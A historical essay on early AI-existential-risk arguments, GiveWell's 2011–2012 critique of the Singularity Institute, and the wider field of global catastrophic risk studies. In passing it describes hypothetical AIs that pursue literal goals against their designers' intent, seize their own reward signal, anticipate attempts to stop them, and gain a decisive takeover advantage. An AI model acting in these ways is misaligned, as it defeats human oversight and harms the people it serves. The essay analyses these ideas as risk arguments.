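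Yudkowsky conceded that splitting a mind into "capability" and "motive" is a human way of looking at it, though a useful one. If a friend who knows the city drives you to the airport, you can predict where you will end up without predicting the turns. He thought designers should plan for a machine that reaches its target just as reliably, the way bridge builders leave a safety margin. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it does not establish how likely such a machine is, which donors needed to know when they compared AI with other causes. Karnofsky later raised the same doubt when he suggested that advanced AI might remain a tool that only displays its answers.

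### Why a nearly right goal is not enough

If the programmers foresaw the trouble and added a rule against killing, the Riemann machine could keep everyone alive but unconscious in warehouses while it used the rest of the planet. If they also required people to be happy, it could drug everyone. Each rule prevents one bad outcome, but the machine still searches for the plan with the best score, which will often come from sacrificing something the rules don't mention.

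The institute expected every short list of rules to fail in this way because human values are complex. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined leaving out only our dislike of boredom. A superintelligence with all our other values might find the best experience and have people repeat it forever. Most of us would think that future had lost almost all its worth, even though only one value was missing.

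Yudkowsky called choosing the wrong goal for an AI a philosophical failure. His example was an idealist who programs an AI to bring about communism, or any other favourite political system, because he expects it to make people happy. If the system makes them miserable, the AI will still pursue it, because its programmer never gave it the goal of making people happy.

A technical failure happens when the goal is fine but the code does something else. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and treat it as their most basic reward. Yudkowsky asked whether the learned pattern would also fit a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence might cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Early tests would give no warning, because a weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Hibbard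 disputed the comparison, and by 2004 he had replaced the proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement correct how the machine recognises happiness.

A superintelligence would presumably understand what its programmers had meant. But the Riemann machine acts on the goal in its code, and nobody's intentions are part of that goal. It would mainly use its understanding to predict when the programmers might try to stop it.

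In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an alternative to giving a machine a list of values. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes overlapped. They might not overlap much, though, and programmers would still have to define precisely what counts as an improved version of someone's wishes.

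The argument is convincing against handwritten rules for a machine with unlimited power, but the precision needed for safety depends on what the machine is for. A system that proves theorems and otherwise leaves the world alone would need far fewer human values than one that arranges the future of humanity. The institute took on the harder task because it wanted a superintelligence that could protect humanity from every other risk.

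### Why AI would decide the other risks

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, far more capable machines will probably follow through an "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's term for machines improving machines. They also argued that this process could destroy everything we value if nobody controls it, but would bring enormous benefits if controlled. They looked for outcomes that many different paths could produce, as evolution has produced eyes by several routes, and did not rely on a detailed forecast.

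The institute also argued that AI should come before other dangers, because averting those would still leave humanity facing superintelligence. If governments prevented an engineered plague or kept nanotechnology under control, humanity would gain some years or decades. A Friendly AI, if built first, could help with both dangers and perhaps protect humanity for billions of years. The institute added that other disasters would be more likely to leave survivors. People in bunkers might live through a war or a pandemic, but a hostile superintelligence could search for them.

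Yudkowsky therefore wanted Friendly AI to come before advanced nanotechnology, which would bring immensely powerful computers. More computing power lets people build AI with less understanding of how it works, but does nothing to make it safe. He joked that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Early in his career he had considered human enhancement as an alternative, hoping that smarter people would handle AI better, but he gave it less attention because he expected it to arrive too late.

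He also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. Governments can guard enriched uranium, but computers are in wristwatches and dishwashers. If one group could use a technology to destroy the world, a ban would have to bind everybody. Raising a hundred million dollars for a small team seemed to him far easier than changing world politics. If the first superintelligence could prevent dangerous rivals, somebody would have to build Friendly AI correctly only once, but on the first attempt. A reviewer of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book thought his chapter was probably the most important in it. The reviewer found its claims about the speed of a takeover implausible, but noted that the argument requires only that whoever comes first gain a large advantage.

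Even if all this is granted, the case for giving AI nearly all the effort depends on numbers. Suppose humanity has a 5 per cent chance of destroying itself before superintelligence arrives, that superintelligence then has a 50 per cent chance of going wrong, and that no danger remains if it goes right. The chance of a good outcome is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 per cent. Cutting the AI risk by a tenth raises this by 4.75 percentage points, while cutting the earlier risk by a tenth raises it by only 0.25. If the two figures were swapped, cutting the earlier risk would help more. It may also be far harder to cut one risk by a tenth than the other. The institute therefore had to show that AI risk was large, that it would come fairly soon, and that research could reduce it decades in advance.

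### Proof before experiment

The institute's researchers expected to make AI safe largely with mathematics. *AI Risk and Opportunity* points out that nobody can run several intelligence explosions and choose the one that goes best. Yudkowsky also feared that some designs would behave well until they became more intelligent than their programmers, so tests on weaker machines would not show that a design was safe.

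Yudkowsky took his model from chip design. Engineers cannot repair a chip with 155 million transistors after they have sold it, so they prove in advance that it works. A person chooses the main steps of the proof, one program fills in the details, and a simpler program checks every line. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. He hoped that an AI could use a similar method each time it rewrote itself, and so keep its original goal through any number of changes.

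Part of the programme was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The best-known mathematical model of a perfect general intelligence was Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which assumes unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky saw from its equations that such a machine would try to take control of its own reward signal. It also treats itself as separate from the world it reasons about, so it might drop an anvil on its own head. His *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) dealt with agents whose choices others can predict, perhaps because the others have a copy of the agent's code. A machine that starts with a faulty decision rule may replace it with one that nobody has examined.

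The problem of keeping a goal stable led to a precise difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose the Riemann machine wants to build a faster successor:

1. It will do so only if it can prove that the successor's actions will serve the goal.
2. The successor acts whenever it finds a proof, in the same formal system, that an action serves the goal.
3. The first machine therefore has to show that whatever this system proves is true.
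4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, stands in the way. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P.
5. A system that could vouch for all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

The machine can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor can approve only one that reasons in a still weaker system, and eventually one of them can't approve any successor at all. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions but no complete one. The result shows that mathematics can expose a flaw in a plausible design before anyone has built it.

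Mathematics could do less for the problem of values, because nobody could state human values as precisely as engineers can state what it means for a chip to multiply correctly. Even a flawless proof that a machine pursues a given goal would protect no one if the goal were wrong. It is also usually easier to write a program that works than to prove that it does, so a less careful team might finish first. Yudkowsky knew that the most successful methods were moving away from his requirements. He complained that neural networks were opaque, and feared that the field would end up with powerful techniques that nobody could make Friendly without starting again.

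Few others were working on the problem. As of January 2006, Yudkowsky had found no major earlier works to cite, and Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe thinking about it before 2000 as mostly speculative. Some supporters thought that raising the alarm was enough of an achievement. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky asked Tallinn whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said that he knew little about its research output and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem in the first place.

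## GiveWell's case: evidence and track record before stakes

Karnofsky asked what the Singularity Institute had produced, a question GiveWell asked of every charity. GiveWell's staff wanted evidence that a programme had measurable effects, and enough openness for outsiders to check that evidence. They also wanted to know what the charity would do with more money, which they called its "room for more funding". A charity can do excellent work and still have little use for another million dollars, for example because it can't find enough nurses to hire.

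Some global health programmes could meet these standards, such as a charity that hands out insecticide-treated nets against malaria. Researchers can test whether nets reduce child deaths by comparing villages with and without them. Surveyors can visit homes to see whether people sleep under the nets, and the charity can say how many more it would buy with the next donation. Donors can use this evidence instead of having to judge how talented the founders are.

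Toby Ord gave donors a reason to care about such measurements. He compared health programmes by how much healthy life each gains per dollar, and stressed that they differ by orders of magnitude. If one programme gains a year of healthy life for $50 and another for $5,000, a donor with $10,000 can gain 200 years through the first or two through the second. Anyone who can read a report can choose the better programme, and doing so achieves as much as giving a hundred times as much money to the worse one.

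The comparison also meant that speculative projects had to compete with the best health programmes, not just an average charity. But if programmes within one field differ so widely, whole fields might differ just as much, and the best field might be one where nobody can measure results yet. Ord himself took existential risk seriously. GiveWell answered that a donor needs some way to tell an outstanding unmeasured project from a worthless one.

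### First contacts, 2010 and 2011

Readers had asked GiveWell several times about the Singularity Institute before Karnofsky answered briefly in *Singularity Summit* (2010), a GiveWell blog post named after the institute's annual conference. He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think giving to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good.

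A reader asked whether anyone who values total well-being must prefer even a small reduction in existential risk to the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky accepted the literal claim but saw an enormous gap between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential-risk charities. He wasn't convinced that any project he had heard of would improve humanity's chances more than everyday good works, which help a little by adding to the resources and skills people can use against any danger.

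Karnofsky's most general complaint, also in GiveWell's comment thread, was that most arguments for giving to existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world and whichever project or staff the donor had in mind. A donor can't use such an argument to choose between projects. Karnofsky preferred projects expected to produce some tangible result in the short or medium term, because their backers find out sooner if they are wrong. He did not object to small probabilities as such. He would have paid to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had been confident in the figure, but he had no comparable figure for the institute's chance of success.

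In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship programme, with others present. He published the notes after Murray and a colleague had commented on them (Karnofsky 2011). According to the notes, the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let it do substantially more, and its representatives said they had no immediate plans for more funding. They said a team to build Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork for one.

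That answer was enough to rule out recommending the institute to new donors. Karnofsky still wanted to know what to tell existing donors, and asked, in stockbrokers' terms, whether the institute was a "hold" or a "sell". He accepted that AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk and that Friendly AI, if it came first, would be astronomically beneficial, but he had doubts about the team and its approach. He thought that if its members had rare insight, they ought to be able to turn it into patents, publications or products that would impress outsiders, such as speech recognition or translation software.

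The institute's representatives were wary of this, because releasing knowledge useful for building general AI could bring on the disaster they hoped to prevent. Their caution was consistent with their beliefs, but it made the institute very hard to evaluate, since an outsider can't tell whether a group is keeping its best technical ideas secret or has none.

Some at the institute later complained that Karnofsky had interviewed the wrong person. Louie Helm, who became its development director in September 2011, said Murray ran a student summer programme and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. Karnofsky replied that he had written to the institute's president, Michael Vassar, who had put him in touch with Murray and had also sent corrections to the notes.

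Helm may have been right that the answers were poor, but the institute had chosen who gave them and had a chance to correct them. By January 2012 its representatives had indicated that it could use more money after all, but Karnofsky was still waiting for them to explain how.

At the February interview, the institute's representatives had named Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, as one of their most impressive supporters. They said he had spent several days looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found nobody. Karnofsky decided that his best next step was probably to talk to Tallinn. They spoke by phone in May 2011, then exchanged emails until late June. In the record GiveWell published, Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who would not insist that the search for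 a cure also produce something to sell.

Karnofsky thought the research was premature, like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn said it was more like defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for that comparison. He thought there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they expected, and trying to defuse it might set it off.

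Tallinn gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within two decades, and Karnofsky did not find this unreasonable. But Karnofsky expected people to build many powerful specialised programs first. For example, a program that could do only philosophy, but did it better than any human, might quickly reproduce all the institute's work and go far beyond it. In that case, research done in 2011 would have made little difference, even if the danger was real and only twenty years away.

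### Three objections

In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He posted it on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it, rather than on GiveWell's blog. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but he said the specific arguments were his alone.

Karnofsky's first objection was that a machine built to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched on an all-powerful machine, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that its design was safe. The proof could contain a mistake or rest on the wrong definition of safety. The machine's values could be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen, or it could have a false picture of the world that became apparent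 only after it had changed a great deal.

Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who pointed out that cryptographers had spent decades learning to prove their systems secure and still made mistakes. He argued more broadly that complicated plans usually fail when people can't test them along the way. He and the institute agreed that getting the goal slightly wrong could be fatal. The institute therefore wanted to develop the theory with great care, while the same risk led Karnofsky to distrust any plan that depended on the theory being right the first time.

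His second objection was that the institute had neglected the possibility of "tool" AI, which calculates and displays an answer without acting on it. Yudkowsky answered this in a post.

The third objection was that the institute's scenario was much more specific than it seemed. It was "conjunctive", meaning that several separate things all had to be true. Karnofsky gave no probabilities for the individual steps, but the effect is easy to see with invented ones. For theoretical work done in 2012 to prevent a disaster, something like the following has to happen:

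1. General AI arrives fairly suddenly, before specialised programs have transformed the study of the problem.
2. It acts in the world to achieve a goal that its designers gave it.
3. The theory worked out years earlier still fits the way it is built.
4. The people who build it know the theory and take the time to use it.
5. The theory is right, and they apply it without a serious mistake.

If each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Someone who finds every step more likely than not can therefore still reach a conclusion that is probably false. At 50 per cent a step, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent.

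Karnofsky's own estimate was more pessimistic than the first of these sums. He saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. One of his reasons was that programmers often can't separate making software intelligent from making it helpful. As far as he knew, the only way to judge whether Watson was intelligent was to see whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. If AI developed in this way, building a machine that worked might already involve making it behave well.

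Multiplying probabilities like this can mislead, though, because almost any event looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and treats each one as uncertain. Tallinn had already used the same kind of argument against Karnofsky in 2011. To dismiss the institute's work, he said, Karnofsky had to believe that the first general AI would be a tool, *and* that it would have no harmful side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to create a more dangerous kind. Tallinn gave that combination less than 10 per cent because it contained "too many ANDs". According to GiveWell's record, Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position but was close enough for their purposes. He thought it even more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete before general AI existed.

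There may also be several routes to the same disaster. If three independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Muehlhauser made an argument of this kind in his reply to Karnofsky. He wrote that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people want, and that research could improve the odds. None of this required a machine that rapidly rewrote itself. Machines could also become dominant if powerful computers became plentiful before anyone knew how to program general intelligence, because people could then copy the first successful program billions of times.

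This is a good reply to someone who thinks AI is probably harmless, but Karnofsky was questioning whether the institute's theory was useful. A danger can have many causes, and a particular remedy may work against only a few of them. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted to train experts who could also judge which kinds of research would stay relevant as AI changed, and did not want to work blindly on one design. That removes some steps from the list, but it also makes the project harder to evaluate in advance, since donors would be paying for a team's future judgement and would have to assess how good the team was.

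A 17 per cent chance of helping to save humanity would also be a remarkable bargain at $500,000 a year, and on Bostrom's view of the stakes, so would a 1 per cent chance. The conjunction objection therefore can't justify refusing to give unless the probability is far smaller than 1 per cent or the work might do harm. Large stakes aren't a reason to give if the donor doesn't know whether the gift will help or harm. Karnofsky believed the institute's work might do harm, because he thought it was encouraging people to build machines that act by themselves, when ordinary software development produced safer ones. He thought its research would most likely have no effect, but if it did affect the risk of extinction, he expected it to increase that risk.

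Other critics said that general AI was too far away to matter, would not be so powerful, or might prefer negotiating with humans to attacking them. Karnofsky listed these doubts but wrote that if they had been the only ones, he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment.

### Judging the organisation

Donors can judge the staff of a charity that repeats a proven programme mostly by its past results. The Singularity Institute was attempting something nobody had done, so Karnofsky thought he had to judge its people directly. He warned that this might seem personal. His criticisms and Muehlhauser's replies follow.

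| Criticism | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| The institute's arguments were vague and did not answer basic objections | Often true; writing clear answers to hundreds of objections took money and people |
| Few impressive people endorsed its specific claims | Generally true; it had not tried very hard to get endorsements |
| It avoided demanding tests of its own ability | Tests were worth having, but products would be a distraction and forecasts over 30 years give no quick feedback |
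| Staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational | They had often overestimated themselves, though he still thought they were more rational than most people |
| Most of its time went to activities other than AI or theory | It first had to attract donors and mathematicians |
| It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009 | It had won judgments against two former employees and now checked its accounts properly |

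The theft came to 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080. The institute had recovered only several thousand dollars by the time Muehlhauser replied.

The complaint about rationality mattered to the institute's supporters because many of them had come to it through Yudkowsky's blog posts on how to reason well. Karnofsky had read most of these posts and enjoyed them. But he thought good essays about rationality did not show that their author was unusually rational, any more than good essays about basketball show that their author can play, so he wanted to see achievements. Muehlhauser replied that rationality predicts success only weakly in psychological research. If so, the institute could not cite its staff's reasoning ability as a reason to expect results.

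Karnofsky had heard Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil named as endorsers, but he had found no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits poorly with the view that AI will be catastrophic by default. Muehlhauser pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI and Yudkowsky's work. That was evidence that experts had noticed the argument, but not that they thought the institute's team could solve the problem.

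Asking for endorsements and results favours established ideas. If experts ignore a new danger, the first people to study it will have no eminent supporters, and without money they may never produce the work that would attract them. Karnofsky answered that if the institute had argued such large claims well, it should have won over more people by 2012. Even a clear statement from Thiel or Kurzweil supporting the institute's case would have changed his view somewhat.

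Muehlhauser agreed with much of the criticism of the institute's past management. He had joined as a researcher in September 2011 and soon became executive director, with no management experience. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He said many of its recent improvements had come from following the advice in standard books on running a charity. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded.

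The objections about AI and the criticisms of the organisation had different consequences for donors. Better accounts and clearer papers would answer many of the organisational complaints, but they would not make a theory of Friendly AI more likely to be relevant in thirty years. If Karnofsky was right about the theory, even an excellent organisation would be wasting money on it, whereas if he was right only about the organisation, a donor could support the same research elsewhere, such as at FHI. The lack of endorsements and feedback gave donors who could not judge the AI arguments themselves a reason to doubt both the claims and the people making them.

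### Why the critics' target welcomed the criticism

Many LessWrong readers praised the post, and one wrote that Karnofsky was the type of person the institute desperately needed to hire. They were used to outsiders dismissing the subject as science fiction, but Karnofsky had read nearly everything they recommended, shared their wish to do as much good as possible, and treated the danger as a serious possibility. He also invited them to change his mind, promising to read up to 50,000 words of replies authorised by the institute. He said he would probably try to raise money for the institute if he came to see it as an outstanding opportunity.

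The institute's new leaders had their own reasons to welcome the criticism. Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky before publication that his complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. The criticism of past management also supported changes Muehlhauser was already making, and it was easier for him to accept than it would have been for someone who had run the institute for ten years.

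They still disagreed about what donors should do. Karnofsky thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving, partly because it would push the institute to improve. He suggested that people determined to reduce existential risk put their donations into a fund set aside for that purpose and wait for better organisations. Muehlhauser replied that it would probably be easier to reform an institute that already had supporters and experience than to start a new one.

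Karnofsky's refusal applied to this charity and its approach, but he thought the wider cause had fairly high potential. GiveWell Labs' agenda already included reducing the risk of global catastrophes, especially those that might cause human extinction.

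## The case for studying many catastrophes together

Some scholars had been studying global catastrophes as a group since the 1990s, well before GiveWell Labs took them up. In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie, a philosopher at Guelph in Canada, discussed nuclear and germ warfare, disease, asteroids, exploding stars, physics experiments and intelligent machines. He also counted some philosophies as risks, because someone who thinks only suffering matters might welcome human extinction. Philosophers remember the book mostly for the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer humanity's prospects from how many people have lived so far. Bostrom and Cirkovic also credit Leslie with stimulating their interest in extreme risk.

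Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) reached a wider public. Beard and Bronson quote him as observing that natural forces and disease caused the worst disasters for most of history, but that people caused the worst of the twentieth century. Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, he worried that millions of people would soon have the skills to make a biological weapon, and that a few of them, or even one fanatic, might do great damage. He called climate change the century's main environmental challenge, and asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas such as superintelligent machines.

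### Putting a price on catastrophe

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law, asked how much money should be spent on preventing such dangers. *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, in *Resources*, gives the rule of thumb from his book *Catastrophe* (2004): spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an asteroid has a one in 100 million chance of killing everyone in a given year. If we value each of six billion lives at $1 million, extinction would cost $6,000 trillion, and Posner's rule would justify spending $60 million a year. According to Resources, the United States was spending about $4 million a year on detection. At the same odds, that amount would be enough only if we valued each life at less than about $67,000.

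The rule is rough because it gives the value of removing the danger completely. A programme that halved the danger would be worth at most $30 million a year. Economists also disagree about how to price the end of humanity, and many people object to pricing it at all. In a later chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner argued that society should be doing much more even on what Baum calls "very weak assumptions" about the dollar value of human survival. He blamed the neglect partly on politicians' short terms of office and partly on large countries' reluctance to pay for small ones.

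Jason Matheny came to the subject from public health. The Lifeboat Foundation, in *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, describes him as a health economist who worked on biological weapons and pandemics. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts, much as a health economist would for a vaccine. This method avoids putting a dollar value on a life, but its answer, like Bostrom's, still depends on whose lives count.

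Some invented figures show the effect on the price. Suppose a $10 billion defence halves a one in a million chance of extinction this century:

- If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next million years, 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake. The defence saves an expected five billion of them, at $2 each.
- If only six billion people now alive count, with 40 years left on average, the defence saves an expected 120,000 years of life, at about $83,000 each.

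The second price is very high compared with malaria nets, but rich countries pay similar prices for some medical treatment. A government could therefore support the defence without accepting Bostrom's view of future people, although GiveWell's donors would have much better uses for the money.

Studying dangers one at a time can also lead people to misjudge how much preventing each one is worth. In an example from an American Economic Association research summary, a society is considering asteroid defence when another project removes the threat of catastrophic climate change. With less danger overall, people can tolerate a little more risk from asteroids, so the defence is worth somewhat less to them, even though its technical difficulty and its effect on the asteroid risk have not changed.

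### The 2008 book and conference

*Global Catastrophic Risks* brought these scattered efforts together. It argues that the risks belong in one book, though they may seem unrelated, because many catastrophes do their damage in similar ways and people make similar mistakes when thinking about them. It also argues that studying them together is practical, because attention and money are scarce and someone who studies a single danger cannot tell whether another is worse or easier to reduce.

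After the introduction, the book has 21 chapters in four parts.

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 8 | The fate of the universe, human evolution, apocalyptic beliefs, biases in judgement, inference from our own survival, risk analysis, insurance, public policy |
| Risks from nature | 3 | Supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, radiation from space |
| Risks from unintended consequences | 5 | Climate change, pandemics, AI, physics experiments, social collapse |
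| Risks from hostile acts | 5 | Nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology, totalitarianism |

One of the book's 13 chapters on particular dangers covered AI, in 38 of about 550 pages. Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism together took up 69 pages. Bostrom and Cirkovic warned readers not to rank the risks by page count, and admitted that they had leaned towards smaller risks that scientists had already studied. They thought superintelligence posed almost no risk yet, because nobody had built it, but could pose an extremely severe risk in the future.

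The contributors met many of their readers at the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Only one of the 21 lectures listed in the programme was about AI. Yudkowsky gave that lecture and another on how to think rationally about the end of the world. Other speakers included specialists in asteroid impacts, influenza, nuclear proliferation, climate science and insurance, and the former British diplomat Crispin Tickell. The organisers also asked participants to estimate the probabilities of various disasters.

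Tickell's policy programme held a workshop with FHI the next day. FHI's record of the meeting, *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), includes a proposal for an international process to assess biotechnologies that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Officials could act on such a proposal without any view on superintelligence or space settlement.

### Cambridge and Baum's institute

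The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge grew partly out of concern about AI. Huw Price later recalled sharing a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, who said that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced him to Rees, and the three founded the centre to use some of Cambridge's scientific talent and reputation to help humanity survive.

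In Oxford, the argument usually started with philosophy and the value of the far future. The Cambridge founders could also draw on ecologists, economists and engineers who already studied large dangers and had contacts in government. But the Cambridge centre had hardly begun hiring researchers by early 2015, so much of its distinctive work came later. Beard and Torres describe a recent strand of research, at certain centres and among scientists from neighbouring fields, that draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. It focuses on global systems, such as those that supply food, and deals less with ethics.

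Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011. Baum had trained in geography and engineering, and Barrett in risk analysis. They were more concerned with finding practical ways to reduce risk than with proving that extinction was the worst possible outcome. In 2013 they and a colleague modelled how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to launch nuclear missiles. Such a model breaks the path to disaster into steps, so that governments can see where an extra check would help most.

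The institute also asked when more research is worth paying for. Research on a danger is valuable if it might lead a donor to choose a better way of reducing it. Barrett measured the improvement by how much more risk each dollar would reduce, which avoided Posner's problem of having to price human lives. This method still required some idea of the probabilities before the research began.

Baum's interest in the environment led to a 2014 paper with Itsuki Handoh, *Integrating the Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk Paradigms*. In 2009 Johan Rockström and other environmental scientists had proposed "planetary boundaries", limits on pressures such as greenhouse gases and fertiliser pollution. Humanity would be reasonably safe within these limits, but exceeding them might cause abrupt environmental change. Baum and Handoh pointed out that environmental change is not necessarily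 a catastrophe for people, and that writers on catastrophe had not defined precisely where a catastrophe begins.

They joined the two ideas through resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. To them, a global catastrophe happens when a shock exceeds the resilience of global human society and pushes it into a much worse state. Their main example was nitrogen and phosphorus. Farmers need both to feed billions of people, but the runoff can deplete the oxygen in lakes and coastal waters. Cutting fertiliser use too quickly could cause hunger, while using too much could damage ecosystems that people depend on. Researchers therefore have to ask how much of either shock society could absorb, as well as where the environmental limit lies.

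This approach defines catastrophe in terms of what societies can withstand, so researchers can use ordinary environmental science to study it. It does not show how bad a collapse would be in the long run, because a society pushed into a much worse state might still recover.

### One defence for several dangers

Large asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so food stocks would help in each case. Suppose a reserve costs $5 billion and is worth $1 billion as protection against asteroids, $2 billion against volcanoes and $3 billion against nuclear winter. Three specialists who each considered only their own danger would reject it, even though its total value of $6 billion exceeds its cost.

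Storing enough food for everyone for several years would be extremely expensive. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce looked instead at foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees and bacteria fed on natural gas. Baum worked with them on the problem. The idea depends on factories, transport and trade still working, which they might not after a nuclear war.

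Robin Hanson suggested refuges for the survivors of almost any disaster, perhaps in deep mines with stored supplies and permanent residents. In the abstracts for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008), he explained that their value depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand a disaster. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, an event slightly worse than one that kills most people will kill them all. A refuge protects some people much better than others, so a few may live through far worse events and rebuild.

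One danger can also make another worse. Hanson's chapter describes how a small disruption might spread through an economy. A judge whose life is in danger starts taking bribes, so thieves expect to escape punishment, and other people stop investing in anything a thief could take. Terrorists might trick a nuclear state into launching its missiles. A totalitarian government might make other disasters more likely, because frightened officials hide bad news. A specialist in one danger could easily miss these links, and might recommend a precaution that increases another risk.

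A broad approach also made it easier to find allies. Sandberg recounts that Peter Taylor, an FHI research associate, started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific knowledge about risk to insurers. Insurers already had methods for earthquakes and storms, and governments had departments for disease and nuclear weapons. In 2023, the Cambridge centre worked with the UN disaster-risk office and the International Science Council on a briefing about catastrophic hazards, according to a review prepared for those two bodies.

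People could join these efforts for different moral reasons. Preventing a pandemic appeals both to someone who cares only about people now alive and to a utilitarian who counts future generations. The two may still disagree about priorities, because someone who follows Bostrom could spend everything on reducing a small chance of extinction and ignore a much more likely disaster that leaves survivors.

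Later work has questioned that choice even on utilitarian grounds. Alexandrie and Eden return to Parfit's comparison of near-extinction with extinction in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*. A summary of their paper, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, explains that the usual argument assumes the population eventually returns to its former path after any catastrophe with survivors. If the population permanently stayed at half its previous level, half of all future lives would be lost. Extinction would still be worse, but preventing the smaller catastrophe would also have enormous long-term value.

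### Why equal attention would waste effort

Some risks are so much larger than others that dividing money equally between them makes little sense. Suppose an engineered disease has a one in 100 chance of ending civilisation this century and an asteroid has a one in a million chance. Removing a thousandth of the disease risk would do ten times as much good as removing all of the asteroid risk.

Baum noted that the natural risks in the 2008 book seemed much less likely than the risks that people help cause. The physics chapter found no credible danger from particle colliders. Bostrom and Cirkovic thought it useful to learn that a feared risk was small, but a donor who learns this has a reason to fund work on other risks instead.

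Neglect also matters, because the first million dollars in a neglected field may pay for obvious work that nobody has done, while another million in an established field may change little. Nuclear weapons already had treaties, inspectors and decades of scientific campaigning, while very few people worked on making advanced AI safe. The exception is a neglected field where nobody yet knows how to make progress, which was Karnofsky's worry about the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy later compared risks on these criteria.

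This is a good argument against equal spending, but Bostrom and Cirkovic never proposed that. They wanted to compare dangers partly so that people could put their effort where it would do the most good. A donor who trusts the comparison may well put nearly everything into one risk. If the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, it looks more sensible to support several kinds of research and some shared defences. Yudkowsky could still object that few of those defences would stop a hostile superintelligence.

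### Hazards, exposure and vulnerability

The 2008 book arranged dangers by cause, but disaster researchers usually distinguish a hazard from the conditions that turn it into a disaster. If the hazard is an earthquake, those conditions are exposure, which is how many people and buildings are in its way, and vulnerability, which is how easily it harms them. The same earthquake might do no damage in an empty desert, limited damage in a city with strong buildings, and terrible damage in a city with weak ones.

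Bostrom and Cirkovic called their categories a convenience. They used earthquakes to show that a "risk from nature" is partly a human creation, and noted that famines were once caused mainly by drought or a shortage of prey but now tend to result from war, market failure and social breakdown. Even so, a list of causes tends to draw attention to the event that starts a disaster and away from the conditions that let it spread.

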